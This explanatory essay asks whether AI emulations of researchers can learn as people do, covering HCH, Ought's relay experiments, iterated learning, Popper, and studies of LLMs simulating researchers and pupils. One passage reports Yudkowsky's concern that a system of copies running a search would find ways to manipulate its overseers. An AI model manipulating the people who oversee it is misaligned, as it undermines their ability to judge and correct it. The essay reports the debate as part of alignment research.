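Builders who can't reproduce how a researcher learns might instead run many copies of the starting person. Each copy works for an hour or a day, writes down its results for the others, and stops. No copy runs long enough to change much, so a snapshot emulation is enough, but anything the group learns has to be written down. If Byrnes is right that notes can't replace changed weights, this design fails on any problem that needs deep new concepts.

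### Trees and chains

Paul Christiano proposed the best-known version in 2016 and named it HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". He imagines a person called Hugh who has a question to answer and a machine he can ask other questions. The machine answers exactly as Hugh would if he also had the machine. In effect, Hugh consults a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on.

Suppose Hugh has to prove a conjecture. He sees that he could prove it using three smaller results, so he gives each one to a copy of himself. A copy may split its result again, until each piece is simple enough to prove directly, and the proofs then go back up the tree. This ends only if each question is easier than the one above it. If Hugh passes on his question unchanged, and every copy does the same, the questions go on forever and nobody proves anything. The definition can also have more than one solution.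 One reader imagined a text so persuasive that anyone who received it as an answer would return the same text. If every copy did this, the machine would still be answering just as Hugh would, so it would still fit the definition.

Christiano keeps the lives short partly because developers can record many thousands of examples of a person working on a question for a day, but they can't collect many ten-year records. They would train a model to imitate a person who has helpers, use that model as the helper in the next round, and repeat, so that nobody ever has to run the whole tree of copies. With ten levels, ten questions from each copy and a day for each, the tree would contain about 1.1 billion copies, who together would do three million years of work. In the discussion of the proposal, one participant guessed that a tree of this size could get from no calculus to general relativity if the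 copies could also send each other references to longer documents, but admitted that most people were less optimistic. The person who had asked replied that a day isn't long enough even to become fluent in calculus.

A chain is simpler than a tree. Each copy reads the notebook that the last one left, works for a day and adds to it. If n(k) is the notebook after k copies, and W is whatever the starting person would write after a day with it, then

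n(k+1) = W(s(0), n(k))

Every copy starts from s(0), the starting person's state. The notebook changes in her place.

### A chain that finds a piece of calculus

Suppose the starting person knows school algebra but no calculus. Someone asks her to make the largest possible open box from a square sheet of card 12 cm wide, by cutting a square of side x from each corner and folding up the sides. A chain of her copies might go like this:

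1. The first copy works out that the volume is V(x) = x(12 − 2x)² and tries whole numbers. She records that x = 1, 2 and 3 give 100, 128 and 108.
2. The second copy tries 1.9 and 2.1 and gets 127.756 and 127.764. She writes that the best value seems to be exactly 2, that the volume barely changes on either side of it, and that she doesn't know why.
3. The third copy puts x = 2 + h into the formula and gets V(2 + h) = 128 − 24h² + 4h³. She notes that there is no term in plain h, so a small step in either direction costs very little.
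4. The fourth copy does the same for any x. The number multiplying h turns out to be 12x² − 96x + 144, or 12(x − 2)(x − 6), which is zero at x = 2 and at x = 6, where nothing is left of the box. She writes a recipe: expand, find what multiplies h, and set it to zero.
5. The fifth copy gets a different problem and solves it in an hour with the recipe.

The quantity that multiplies h is the derivative, so the chain has found part of calculus, although no copy had more than a day to learn. It succeeded because the second and third copies asked good questions, which is much harder for people who don't know what they are looking for. The fifth copy can also use the recipe without understanding it, so she may not notice when it fails, for instance when the best x is at the edge of the allowed range.

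The notebook also takes longer to absorb as it grows. If each copy has ten hours and spends eight catching up, ten hours of new work takes five copies. If catching up takes all ten, no number of copies will make progress until one of them finds a shorter way to explain what the others know.

### Agents who can learn algebra in a day

In the 2018 exchange that MIRI published, Christiano challenged Yudkowsky to name a bottleneck that such a system couldn't get past. Yudkowsky's answer starts with someone less educated than the person in the box example. She is smart but knows only arithmetic, and each copy of her can get as far as understanding algebra in her single day. He asked how a system of these copies would invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that uses second derivatives (how quickly the slopes change) without writing out the full table of them.

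He chose the example because it has no simple metaphor. Most people can get some idea of a second derivative by thinking about acceleration, but he knew of no similar picture that would let someone without calculus use Hessian-free optimization in an engineering design. Even if one existed, someone who didn't understand calculus would be very unlikely to invent it. The only way he could see for the copies to succeed was by following instructions for a program none of them understood, like "an immortal dog that's been trained to operate a Turing machine".

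If the group understood something that no single copy did, the reason for trusting the copies would be lost. Yudkowsky thinks a person's good intentions apply only to what she understands. He borrows John Searle's thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following written rules. If the whole room understands Chinese and the man does not, his taste in food has no influence on what the room orders in a restaurant. In the same way, kind and honest copies can't direct a project if none of them can tell whether the group is using Hessian-free optimization for good or bad ends. If the group ended up running something like an evolutionary search for answers that the copies approve of, Yudkowsky would expect the search to find ways of manipulating them.

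His other example was a Go-playing network that plays better the longer it runs, up to a limit. Developers could save time by training a second network to jump straight to the first one's later states, but this wouldn't improve play beyond that limit, because the system gets no outside signal about which moves win. AlphaGo, which Christiano had offered as a model for his approach, does get that signal, from the rules of Go. Yudkowsky concluded that a system of copies can only be as good as the starting person would eventually become. He was less worried about a civilisation of long-lived Christianos, and thought it "could do nice things".

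Christiano agreed that his method couldn't beat letting a person think for as long as she liked. He didn't consider this a serious objection, because he thought that even people with only a short time each would eventually converge on good enough answers. He also denied assuming that a system made of trustworthy parts must be trustworthy. He thought systems go wrong because of particular optimisation pressures within them, so he planned to build weak agents without those pressures, combine them in ways that don't introduce any, and repeat. He conceded that well-meaning copies could still end up carrying out a harmful search, in which case "we're back to square one".

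The remaining question was whether people can break hard thinking into small pieces. Christiano wanted to settle it by experimenting on simple tasks where he and Yudkowsky expected different results. He didn't plan to attempt Hessian-free optimization itself, because inventing new algorithms was far beyond machine learning in 2018. Neither of them described how a series of one-day copies would get from algebra to calculus and beyond. The box example suggests that the first steps are possible for someone who already knows algebra. Yudkowsky's starting person would spend her whole day relearning algebra before she could read the third copy's notes.

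### Ramanujan's continued fraction

Another dispute concerns knowledge that its owner can't put into words. Christiano hoped that HCH could come to know whatever an AI system it was overseeing knew. In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Alex Zhu asked whether HCH could keep up with a theorem-proving AI that reasoned like Srinivasa Ramanujan, the Indian mathematician who compiled nearly 3,900 results and credited his family goddess with his insights. Zhu thought copies working through explicit verbal steps could check the AI's results, as later mathematicians checked Ramanujan's, but he saw no reason why they should be able to reproduce the intuitions that led to them.

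One of Zhu's examples was a puzzle about a street with houses numbered 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of house x add up to the same total as the numbers to its right. Ramanujan reportedly knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction and gave one that solved the whole class of problems.

A commenter on Zhu's post argued that this was less mysterious than it sounds. Setting the two sums equal gives x² = n(n + 1)/2, and multiplying by 8 and rearranging gives

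(2n + 1)² − 8x² = 1

This is a case of Pell's equation. Mathematicians traditionally solve it with continued fractions, which Ramanujan used throughout his work. The continued fraction for √2 produces the approximations 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169 and 577/408. Every second one, starting with the first, has the form (2n + 1)/2x, so the last gives n = 288 and x = 204, the only solution in the range. The commenter thought an experienced mathematician could see the connection to Pell's equation within a minute, and quoted an account of Bruce Berndt, who proved all 3,542 theorems in the notebooks that Ramanujan filled before he went to Cambridge. Berndt is convinced that Ramanujan worked everything out step by step, including the fact about the taxi number 1729, which he had written down years before he recited it in hospital.

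This answers Zhu's worry about gifts that nobody can explain, but it doesn't help the short-lived copies much. The commenter attributed Ramanujan's speed to the hundreds or thousands of hours he had spent on that kind of mathematics. A copy of someone who has already put in those hours starts each day with that speed. But if the problem requires a sense for mathematics that the starting person has never studied, every copy starts without that sense.

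Another reader thought HCH could manage by working out the theorem-prover's method and then using it. Christiano had assumed that if HCH could simulate some computation with a budget of N, then a budget of kN, where k is a small constant, would let it gain all the knowledge in that computation. The reader suspected that the budget needed might grow much faster than N, because copies could need new theory to understand a tangled method, and there's no obvious limit on how long new theory takes to develop.

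### Ten minutes each

Ought, a research organisation that tested Christiano's ideas with people in place of models, tested a chain of this kind between September and November 2018. In *Solving math problems by relay*, Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans describe how programmers took turns on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing code. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document for notes and a shared code editor, then handed over to someone who had seen none of the work. The first player saw only the puzzle. A chain ended when someone computed the right answer, which the website could confirm. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that a player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve a puzzle.

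They recruited 103 programmers, who started 40 puzzles, spent 48 hours on them and solved four. Ought's *Progress update* (2018) gives slightly lower totals of 98 people and 47 hours, and counts 281 turns. That averages seven turns or 70 minutes per puzzle, which is within the range one person would need, so most of the chains probably stopped too early to show whether they would have worked. Players solved one puzzle after three attempts. They made 13 attempts at another puzzle and got an answer that was off by only about one part in a hundred million, which still counted as a failure.

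The longest chain, in which forty-one players spent almost seven hours on one puzzle without solving it, is better evidence. They failed largely because of one wrong line of code. Each player had ten minutes, which was too short to understand both the problem and the program well enough to find the mistake. This is like the catching-up problem in the notebook, with a hidden error added. One player remembered opening ten-page documents with no clear next step and sometimes spending the whole turn reading them. That player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

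Ought listed a few strategies that seemed helpful, such as spending part of a turn preparing the next one by restating the problem more simply, writing tests for each part, and keeping a list of tasks. It didn't think it had yet learned anything substantial about which were most promising. A reader of the relay write-up suggested having one player in every few only reorganise the notes. This might help later players catch up, but the player reorganising the notes would still have to understand the material well enough to simplify it.

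Ought also tried a tree design with software called Mosaic, in which people answered reading comprehension questions by splitting them into smaller ones. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours this way, or roughly 6 to 24 times as long. In the MIRI exchange, Christiano said that even a tenfold slowdown compared with other AI projects would almost certainly make his approach fail. But Ought's participants were beginners working in hour-long sessions. Ought called the experiments exploratory and thought the same people could learn to answer such questions reliably with more practice and time.

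People are also poor stand-ins for copies in some respects. The players were mostly strangers with very different levels of skill, while copies of one person would share her notation and habits. An emulation built on a language model can also read ten pages in seconds. But copies are likely to miss the same bugs. AI coding agents now routinely leave notes for a later session, but most of that work uses skills the model already has, so it is better evidence that notes can keep track of a plan than that they can pass on a new concept. The CL-bench tasks, most of which models failed, are closer to what each copy would have to do.

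### What a chain of learners settles on

Christiano expects short-lived people to converge eventually. Research on how languages change includes a mathematical result about what a chain of learners converges to. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyses chains in which each person learns a language only from the sentences of the person before. Each Bayesian learner has a prior, the probabilities she gives to the possible languages before she hears anything, and combines it with what she hears to get a posterior. If all the learners have the same prior and each picks a language at random in proportion to her posterior, the chain ends up reflecting only the prior, whatever the first learner heard.

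Suppose one learner's hypothesis h is drawn from the prior p(h). She produces data d with probability p(d|h), so the pair (h, d) has probability p(h)p(d|h). The next learner draws her hypothesis from p(h|d), which is the proportion of each h among the pairs that contain d. Averaged over all the data she might receive, her hypothesis also follows p(h). A chain that has reached the prior therefore stays there, and it will get there from any starting point as long as every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other.

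Suppose a chain of copies is researching whether an established method will work on a new problem (hypothesis A) or won't (hypothesis B). The starting person gives A an 80% chance. The first copy runs a decisive test and finds that the method fails, so she is certain of B. Each copy leaves a one-word verdict, A or B, which matches her belief nine times out of ten. The next copy treats it as a clue that is right 90% of the time.

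If that copy reads "B", the probability she gives to A is

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 31%

If she reads "A", it is 0.72/0.74, or about 97%. Someone who follows a believer in B will therefore believe A with probability 0.9 × 31% + 0.1 × 97%, which is about 37%. Someone who follows a believer in A will switch to B about 9% of the time. Repeating the calculation gives:

| Copy | Chance that she believes the old method will work |
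|---|---|
| 1st, who ran the test | 0% |
| 2nd | 37% |
| 3rd | 57% |
| 4th | 68% |
| 6th | 77% |
| 11th | 80% |

By the eleventh copy, almost none of the test's effect remains, because each step keeps only a fraction 1 − 0.374 − 0.094, or about 53%, of the remaining distance from the prior. Griffiths and Kalish show that this fraction approaches 1 as copying becomes more accurate. With perfect copying, every later copy keeps the first copy's conclusion, even if it is wrong.

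The result changes if each copy adopts the more probable hypothesis. With 90% reliable notes, she always believes the note, errors in both directions are equally common, and the chain ends up at A half the time and at B half the time. If the notes are only 70% reliable, a copy who reads "B" still gives A a 63% chance, so she picks A every time and the finding is lost after one step. The prior therefore determines the outcome when notes are 70% reliable, but has much less influence when they are 90% reliable. This fits Griffiths and Kalish's general result that the outcome for such learners depends on both the prior and how much information gets through. There is also some evidence that people behave like the simpler model. In *Iterated Learning*, Kalish and colleagues (2007) had chains of people learn mathematical functions from one another and found the predicted drift toward the learners'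 own biases.

### Fresh data and what the notes keep

The chain forgets because each copy reapplies the same 80% prior to a verdict that already includes it. If this continues, new data helps only a little. Suppose B is true and each copy runs a new experiment that points the right way 70% of the time, then combines the result with her prior and the one-word note she was left. By the same calculation, the chain settles at a 74% chance of believing A, slightly below the prior. Even after thousands of experiments, most copies would still be wrong, because each one passes on only a single word.

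The outcome is very different if the notes contain the experimental results themselves. After 20 experiments, typically 14 will favour B and 6 will favour A. Each result changes the odds by a factor of 7/3, so the surplus of eight results for B turns the 4 to 1 odds in favour of A into 4 × (3/7)⁸, which leaves A with a probability of less than half a percent. The copies have the same prior as before, but now it counts only once. So a chain of emulated researchers should pass on not only its conclusions but also its measurements and failed attempts, with enough detail to judge them. This makes the notebook longer, however, which brings back the relay players' problem.

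The drift keeps bringing the group back to what the starting person would think, so people who chose this design because they trust her may welcome some of it. But it also brings back her mistakes, so the tendency that makes the design trustworthy is the reason it learns slowly.

Notes work relatively well in mathematics because a copy who doubts a written proof can check it. Wiles's choice of the prime 3 could have been passed on in a notebook, because later copies could read the theorem that justified it. His judgements about which approach deserved another year of work would be harder to convey. In 1986 he believed that the techniques of Iwasawa theory would be enough, and each copy made that summer would start the day believing it, whatever the other copies had found out. To change his mind by midday, the notes would have to condense the months of failure that first changed it.

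## Predicting the finished learner without running the learning

The designs so far make an emulation do the learning, either in one long life or in many short ones. Builders could instead try to have a model predict what the person would say once she had finished. The model would take the starting person, s(0), and a description of what she is about to study, and predict the endpoint without computing the states in between. Yudkowsky's second Go network predicts the first network's later states in this way. Developers can train it because they can run the first network and record where it ends up. To train a similar model of people, they would need endpoints recorded from somebody who has already done the learning.

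### Joe after a month of category theory

Byrnes doubts that a frozen model can imitate how Joe learns, but he concedes that it can sometimes imitate the result. For example, he thinks language models are good at imitating "Joe + 1 month of learning introductory category theory". Category theory is a branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them.

This is probably because many people have learned introductory category theory and written about it at every stage, in homework solutions, confused forum questions, and blog posts about ideas they had just understood. A model trained on these texts has seen plenty of examples of what people say after a month of study. If it also has a record of Joe, it only needs to combine the two. Suppose Joe is a programmer who wants a concrete example before he'll accept a definition. Other programmers like him have written about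 learning the subject, and the model can draw on what they wrote. The model already learned category theory in training, so it doesn't have to learn it as Joe would.

This gives Joe the typical change for people like him. Suppose people who start at his level gain between 10 and 50 points on a test over the month, and 30 on average. The model's best guess for Joe is a gain of 30, which could be wrong by up to 20 points in either direction because of whatever is distinctive about how he learns. The guess is probably also too high, since people who give up in the second week write less about category theory than people who carry on.

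Even so, this kind of jump could save an emulation a lot of time on material that others have already mastered. The duality theorems of Poitou and Tate were in print before Wiles started, so a model might have produced a version of him who already knew them. But in the summer of 1986 nobody, including Wiles, knew he would need them, and he found that out by working on the problem. A model could not have given him Flach's construction in the same way, because no one had yet learned it.

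### Popper's argument, step by step

Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, argued that nobody can predict knowledge of this last kind. He was attacking what he called historicism, the belief, which he attributed to Marx among others, that there are laws from which the future course of history can be worked out. The preface to his *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) puts the argument in five steps:

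1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So the basic aim of historicism is misconceived.

Few people would dispute the first step. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) gives the example of antibiotics, whose discovery changed history in ways nobody could have foreseen.

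The argument depends on its second step. Popper's reason for it, quoted in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, is that if knowledge really grows, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". He found this convincing but admitted that it was not a proof. He said he had a proof elsewhere, which he eventually published in *The Open Universe* (1982). That proof was meant to show that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results by scientific methods. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he inferred from this that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge.

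McDonough illustrates the third step with Thomas Malthus, who expected a growing population to run out of food because he couldn't know what people would later learn about farming and birth control. But as Popper himself said, the step follows only for the parts of history that new knowledge affects. He allowed that economists, for example, can predict what will happen under specified conditions. The last two steps concern historians and have no bearing on emulation.

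Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the second step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that people will have but don't have now, then nobody has it now. The essay compares this to a professor telling a class that they won't know some of the exam answers, because it's impossible to know the answer to a question you don't know the answer to. That is true of such questions, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any. The essay still predicts plenty of future knowledge that nobody anticipates, and disputes only Popper's claim to have established this by logic.

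The essay also mentions a milder reply, that people can know roughly what is coming without knowing the details. Some people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build it. A well-informed mathematician in the autumn of 1986 could have predicted that if Wiles succeeded, he would have proved that semistable elliptic curves are modular, because Ribet had just shown that this was enough to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. The prediction would have been correct, but it wouldn't have helped anyone find the proof.

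### An emulation that discovers

If a model in 1986 had stated Wiles's endpoint in full, its output would have included the proof, and mathematicians would have had the proof that year. This doesn't contradict Popper's second step, because the proof would no longer have been future knowledge. So the step can't rule out a machine that produces new knowledge. It only implies that such a machine has made a discovery, even if its builders call it a prediction. A learner emulation is meant to make discoveries, so Popper's argument is no more of an obstacle to it than it was to Wiles.

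Popper's claim about self-prediction is narrower. A simple example, which is not his own proof, shows why it is plausible. If a machine is built to announce today what it will print tomorrow and then print something else, its announcement will always be wrong. Similarly, a machine that can find its later results only by running through all its own steps can't predict them before it reaches them. Neither case prevents a machine from getting ahead of a different, slower system. A faithful emulation of Wiles running at a hundred times his speed would get through his eight years in about a month, if its colleagues could keep up.

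The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a distinction of Popper's that separates Joe's case from Wiles's. Popper thought most scientific predictions are conditional, of the form "if X happens, then Y will." Long-range prophecies, such as the date of an eclipse, are possible only for systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent. Learning introductory category theory is fairly recurrent, since thousands of people have gone through the same books and made the same mistakes. A person inventing a subject has no such predecessors. A prediction might also change what it predicts. McDonough points out that capitalists could read Marx and act to prevent the revolution he forecast. If someone had told Wiles in 1991 that he would eventually return to the approach he was dropping, he might never have dropped it.

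So Popper's argument doesn't forbid direct prediction in a new field, but it makes the design less attractive. To report what a researcher would conclude when no one has yet reached that conclusion, a model must make the discovery itself, by whatever methods it has, and then write it up in her voice. A model that is good enough at mathematics may succeed, but she might never have found its answer or agreed with it. The case for emulating a trusted researcher depends on copying her, and here only the wording would come from her.

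### Predicting what 217 researchers did next

*Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test so far of whether a model can predict a researcher's thinking on a new subject. The team collected 3,422 first-author papers by 217 researchers in artificial intelligence. Ten senior PhD students prepared the papers of 100 researchers by hand, and software prepared the rest. The team extracted the background, motivation, approach and solution from each paper's introduction and treated these as a written record of how the author solved the problem.

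They then sorted each researcher's papers by topic and held out the most recent topic. The held-out papers were typically about two years newer than the others. The models had to write out how the researcher would think through the problems in those papers, under five conditions:

- with no information about her;
- with the extracted reasoning from another researcher's papers, picked at random;
- with the reasoning from her own papers on earlier topics;
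- with the reasoning from her other papers on the held-out topic;
- with her actual reasoning on the problem itself, as an upper limit.

Another model, GPT-5-nano, scored how close each answer came to the real introduction in meaning, from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (highly consistent). These are the results for the 100 researchers whose papers the students prepared by hand:

| Model | No history | Another researcher's | Her earlier topics | Her papers on the same topic | Her actual reasoning |
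|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 3.22 | 2.94 | 3.13 | 3.44 | 3.63 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 3.41 | 3.19 | 3.33 | 3.59 | 3.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 3.48 | 3.27 | 3.42 | 3.59 | 3.86 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.64 | 3.49 | 3.62 | 3.72 | 3.99 |

The third condition is the one that matters for an emulation, because it uses the researcher's past to predict her thinking on something new. Gu and colleagues note that every model scored 0.13 to 0.19 points higher with her own history than with a stranger's, and conclude that models can adapt to a particular person. But the answers were slightly worse with her own history than with none. The gap therefore exists because a stranger's papers made the answers worse, perhaps only because their topics were more remote.

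The judge also rated five finer qualities, including the researcher's basic premises, her preferences among methods and the approaches she avoids. GPT-5.1 did score higher on these when given her earlier work, by 0.02 to 0.10 points. Some of that gain may be automatic, because the ratings depend partly on consistency with the earlier papers, which the model had just read.

Three senior PhD students also rated the answers by hand, for one paper from each of the 100 researchers. When GPT-5.1 had a researcher's work on earlier topics as input, they judged that 9% of its answers were unrelated to her thinking, 51% simply imitated her past research, 38% attempted her way of thinking and failed, and 2% succeeded. When the model had her other papers on the same topic, failed attempts rose to 67%, but successes rose only to 4%. Gu and colleagues call the models lazy when they have only the older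 work, because they tend to copy a technique or an experimental setup from it. A model doing this with Wiles's record in 1986 would have predicted more Iwasawa theory, as he did himself that summer, and would have missed that he was going to replace it.

Training didn't help much either. Versions of Llama 3.1 trained separately on each scholar scored 3.21 for meaning, against 3.22 for the untrained version. A single version trained on all the scholars matched more of their words, but its score for meaning fell to 3.03. Qwen 3 scored 3.33 when given the scholar's earlier work, and instructions based on psychological theories of problem solving raised that to 3.64. The instructions may have made its answers better in general rather than more like the scholar's.

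These numbers are limited evidence. The scores come from a small language model and seem to reflect general ability as much as resemblance to the researcher. GPT-5.1 scored 3.64 with no information about her, while Llama 3.1 scored 3.63 when given her actual reasoning. The human raters agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.43 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), so a few changed ratings could double the 2% or eliminate it. Introductions are also a poor record of thinking because, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge, discussion with colleagues, revision and the conventions of the field all shape them.

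The models are also old by now. Stronger ones may do better, but they would probably score higher in the no-history condition too. To show that it was predicting a particular person, a model would have to score higher with her history than without it. Her publication record also leaves out most of what led her to the new topic, such as a conversation, a new colleague or a failed project, and no model can recover that from her old papers.

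### Models that already know the answer

Tests on the past have a further problem, because the model's training data may include the outcome. A current language model that plays the Wiles of 1986 has almost certainly been trained on text about the proof he finished in 1994, so if it suggests using the prime 3, it may be repeating that text rather than predicting. The held-out papers in the benchmark of 217 researchers were also publicly available, so some of the models may have trained on them. That would help explain how GPT-5.1 did so well without any history.

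Researchers had noticed this leakage of later knowledge by 2024, when the TimeChara benchmark asked models to play fictional characters at particular points in their stories. The models of the time often gave away things the character hadn't yet found out. Around the same time, Chuang and colleagues had groups of language-model agents with assigned opinions discuss subjects such as climate change. The agents tended to drift toward the scientifically accurate view, even where real people would have gone on disagreeing, unless the prompt gave them a confirmation bias.

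That drift is useful in an assistant but makes an emulation less faithful. Wiles spent about two years on an extension of Flach's method that didn't work out. An emulation that kept drifting toward the correct approach would have finished sooner, but its path would no longer have been evidence of how he would judge an unsolved problem. Models trained only on old text, such as talkie, avoid most of this drift but are much weaker.

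### Simulated pupils

Education researchers have studied the problem most closely, because they want to test lessons and tutoring software on simulated pupils. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026), a theoretical paper with no experiments, calls it the "competence paradox", because a broadly capable model has to behave like someone who understands only part of a subject. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) uses the term "competence leakage" for knowledge or reasoning that doesn't fit what the simulated pupil is supposed to know, even if it is correct.

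In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) measured the size of the effect by comparing six language models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6, who had given 71,789 answers to reading comprehension questions. They told the models to answer as a typical fifth-grader would, and reminded them that the pupil might not always be right. The pupils got 68.7% of the questions right, while the models got between 95.6% and 98.5%. The more capable models were generally further from the pupils. Even random guessing gave a spread of individual scores closer to the pupils' than any of the models did.

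They then limited what a model could remember. The model read the text once, wrote down at most four facts, and had to answer the questions from those facts alone. This shrank the gap between the simulated and real pupils' averages from 28 percentage points to about 4 for Llama 3.3, and from 30 to 9 for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

The simulated pupils still tended to miss different questions from the real pupils. For Llama 3.3 with the memory limit, the correlation between how hard each question was for simulated and real pupils was 0.30, compared with 0.90 between two halves of the real pupils. Choosing the four facts at random worked about as well as letting the model choose the important ones. Balog and Bakken say that restricting the information makes the scores more realistic, but they do not claim that their method reproduces how a child reads and remembers.

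Another approach is to have a separate program, not the language model, decide whether the pupil succeeds. *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* (2026) describes a graph of the pieces of knowledge that each question requires, with a probability that the pupil has mastered each one. If a question needs three pieces with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the pupil gets it right with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 36%. The program draws at random for each piece in turn, and the first one to fail determines her mistake. This prevents the model from solving the problem anyway, but it requires someone to know in advance what the pieces are, which is possible for school fractions but not for a proof that nobody has found.

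*HACHIMI-II* (2026) predicts what a learner will do instead of having a model play the learner. A model playing a weak student tends either to solve the problem anyway or to make a mistake in a step the real student would have managed. In simulated dialogues on two tutoring datasets, the method reproduced real errors, with the same kind of knowledge failing at the same place in the same way, 1.8 to 5.1 times as often as the best competing method. That is a large relative improvement, though it doesn't mean the method gets most errors right. Direct prediction ought to work here because many pupils have made the same mistakes before.

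Most of these tests assess a pupil at one moment, but an emulated researcher has to change, and for the right reasons. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) examines whether a simulated misconception remains stable when a tutor interacts with the pupil. Real misconceptions are persistent patterns of reasoning, so a pupil who gives one up at the first hint probably never had it. *StudentSim* (2026) also cites a study in which instructors found simulated students too attentive, too sophisticated in their language, emotionally flat, and inconsistent from one turn to the next.

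### Learning curves

One study did find that language models can improve much as pupils do. *TutorGym* (Weitekamp, Siddiqui and MacLellan, 2025) connected models to existing tutoring programs, which break each problem into small steps and mark every step as right or wrong. Each model kept a record of its attempts in its input, so it learned in context while its weights stayed the same. The paper compares the models' learning curves, which show how performance changes with practice, with those of real students, and describes the models' curves as remarkably human-like.

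This seems to conflict with Balog and Bakken's results, in which the models were nearly perfect from the start. The difference is probably that the models in TutorGym had something left to learn. When Weitekamp and colleagues tested models as tutors in the same programs, the models chose a correct next step only about 52% to 70% of the time and did no better than chance at spotting wrong ones. They didn't have to pretend to be ignorant, at least about the way these programs required them to work. If that's right, newer models that make fewer mistakes would produce learning curves less like those of humans.

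Weitekamp and colleagues put "learn" in quotation marks when describing what the language models did, and they distinguish playing a student from simulating learning. They favour older programs with an explicit learning mechanism, which infer rules from a few worked examples. Several of these programs have reproduced students' learning curves without being fitted to the students' data. That is stronger evidence about a mechanism than a matching curve from a model trained on a great deal of mathematics, though it comes from school subjects, where the rules are fairly simple.

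A learning curve also gives little information about any one person. Two pupils can improve at the same rate while holding opposite misconceptions, and a class average can look smooth even when every pupil improved in sudden jumps.

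## When the starting person fixes the endpoint and when not

Any real emulation will start out slightly different from the person and will learn slightly differently. How much this matters depends on whether learning shrinks or magnifies these differences.

### A model of the gap

Let d(t) be the distance between the person's state and the emulation's state at step t, on a scale where 1 is roughly the difference between her and an ordinary colleague. Two things change this distance as they learn. Learning itself may bring two different states closer together or push them apart, even if the emulation has exactly her update rule. L is the factor by which it multiplies the gap at each step. The emulation's update rule will also be slightly wrong, which adds a new error, ε, at each step. Together these give

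d(t+1) = L·d(t) + ε

Strictly, the right-hand side is an upper limit, because the two effects could partly cancel. Repeating the step t times gives

d(t) = Lᵗ·d(0) + ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵗ⁻¹)

The first term is what remains of the error in copying the starting person. The second adds up the errors in the update rule, each of them shrunk or magnified by all the steps that came after it. Here are some examples:

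| L | Update error ε | Starting gap | Gap after 10 steps | After 25 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 1.10 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 1.17 |
| 1.1 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 1.16 |

In the first two rows, where L is 0.9, an emulation that starts out as different from her as a colleague would be ends up no further from her than one that starts as a perfect copy. The gap settles at ε/(1 − L), here 0.1, where the shrinking balances the new error. Halving the update error halves this gap, but making the starting copy more accurate doesn't change it. So if learning shrinks differences, the builders should focus on making the updates accurate and can worry less about the accuracy of the starting copy.

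When L is exactly 1, the starting gap stays the same and the update errors add up linearly. The fidelity of the starting person and of the update rule both matter, and a longer project needs a better update rule.

When L is 1.1, a starting gap of 0.01, or one hundredth of the difference between colleagues, grows 117-fold in 50 steps, leaving the emulation about as different from her as a colleague is. Where she ends up depends heavily on exactly who she was at the start, which also makes it very hard to copy her well enough. Keeping the final gap below 0.1 would require a starting gap below about 0.0009 for 50 steps, and below about 0.000007 for 100. Even a perfect starting copy would not be enough if each update had an error of 0.001, because after 50 steps the gap would be about as large as one that started at 0.01 (last row).

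The model is crude. L is unlikely to be a single number, and it could be above 1 while a researcher is searching for an approach and below 1 once the problem leaves her few options. If it is 1.1 for 25 steps and then 0.9 for another 25, the final gap is 78% of its original size. L could also differ between parts of a person. An emulation that doesn't know a standard theorem can look it up in an afternoon, but one with slightly different taste in problems may choose different problems from hers every year. The gap can't grow forever, because there is a limit to how different two people can be. A person also partly causes her own experiences, so L has to include the effect of a drifted emulation choosing different books to read, which probably makes L larger.

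### Looking for L

Nobody has measured L for research. The obvious experiment would set several copies of one researcher to work on the same problem from slightly different starting points, but researchers can't be copied. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, did a version of the experiment on neural networks in training. They trained a network up to some point, copied it, changed the copy's weights slightly, and then trained both to the end on the same data in the same order, so any difference at the end came from the change in weights.

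Researchers tested whether the two finished networks had found the same solution by blending their weights in varying proportions and checking whether the blends made more errors than the originals. Changing a single weight early in training was enough to send the two networks to different solutions, but the same change later was not. Pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than networks starting from random weights, although this varied a lot between tasks, and some language models became less stable with more pre-training.

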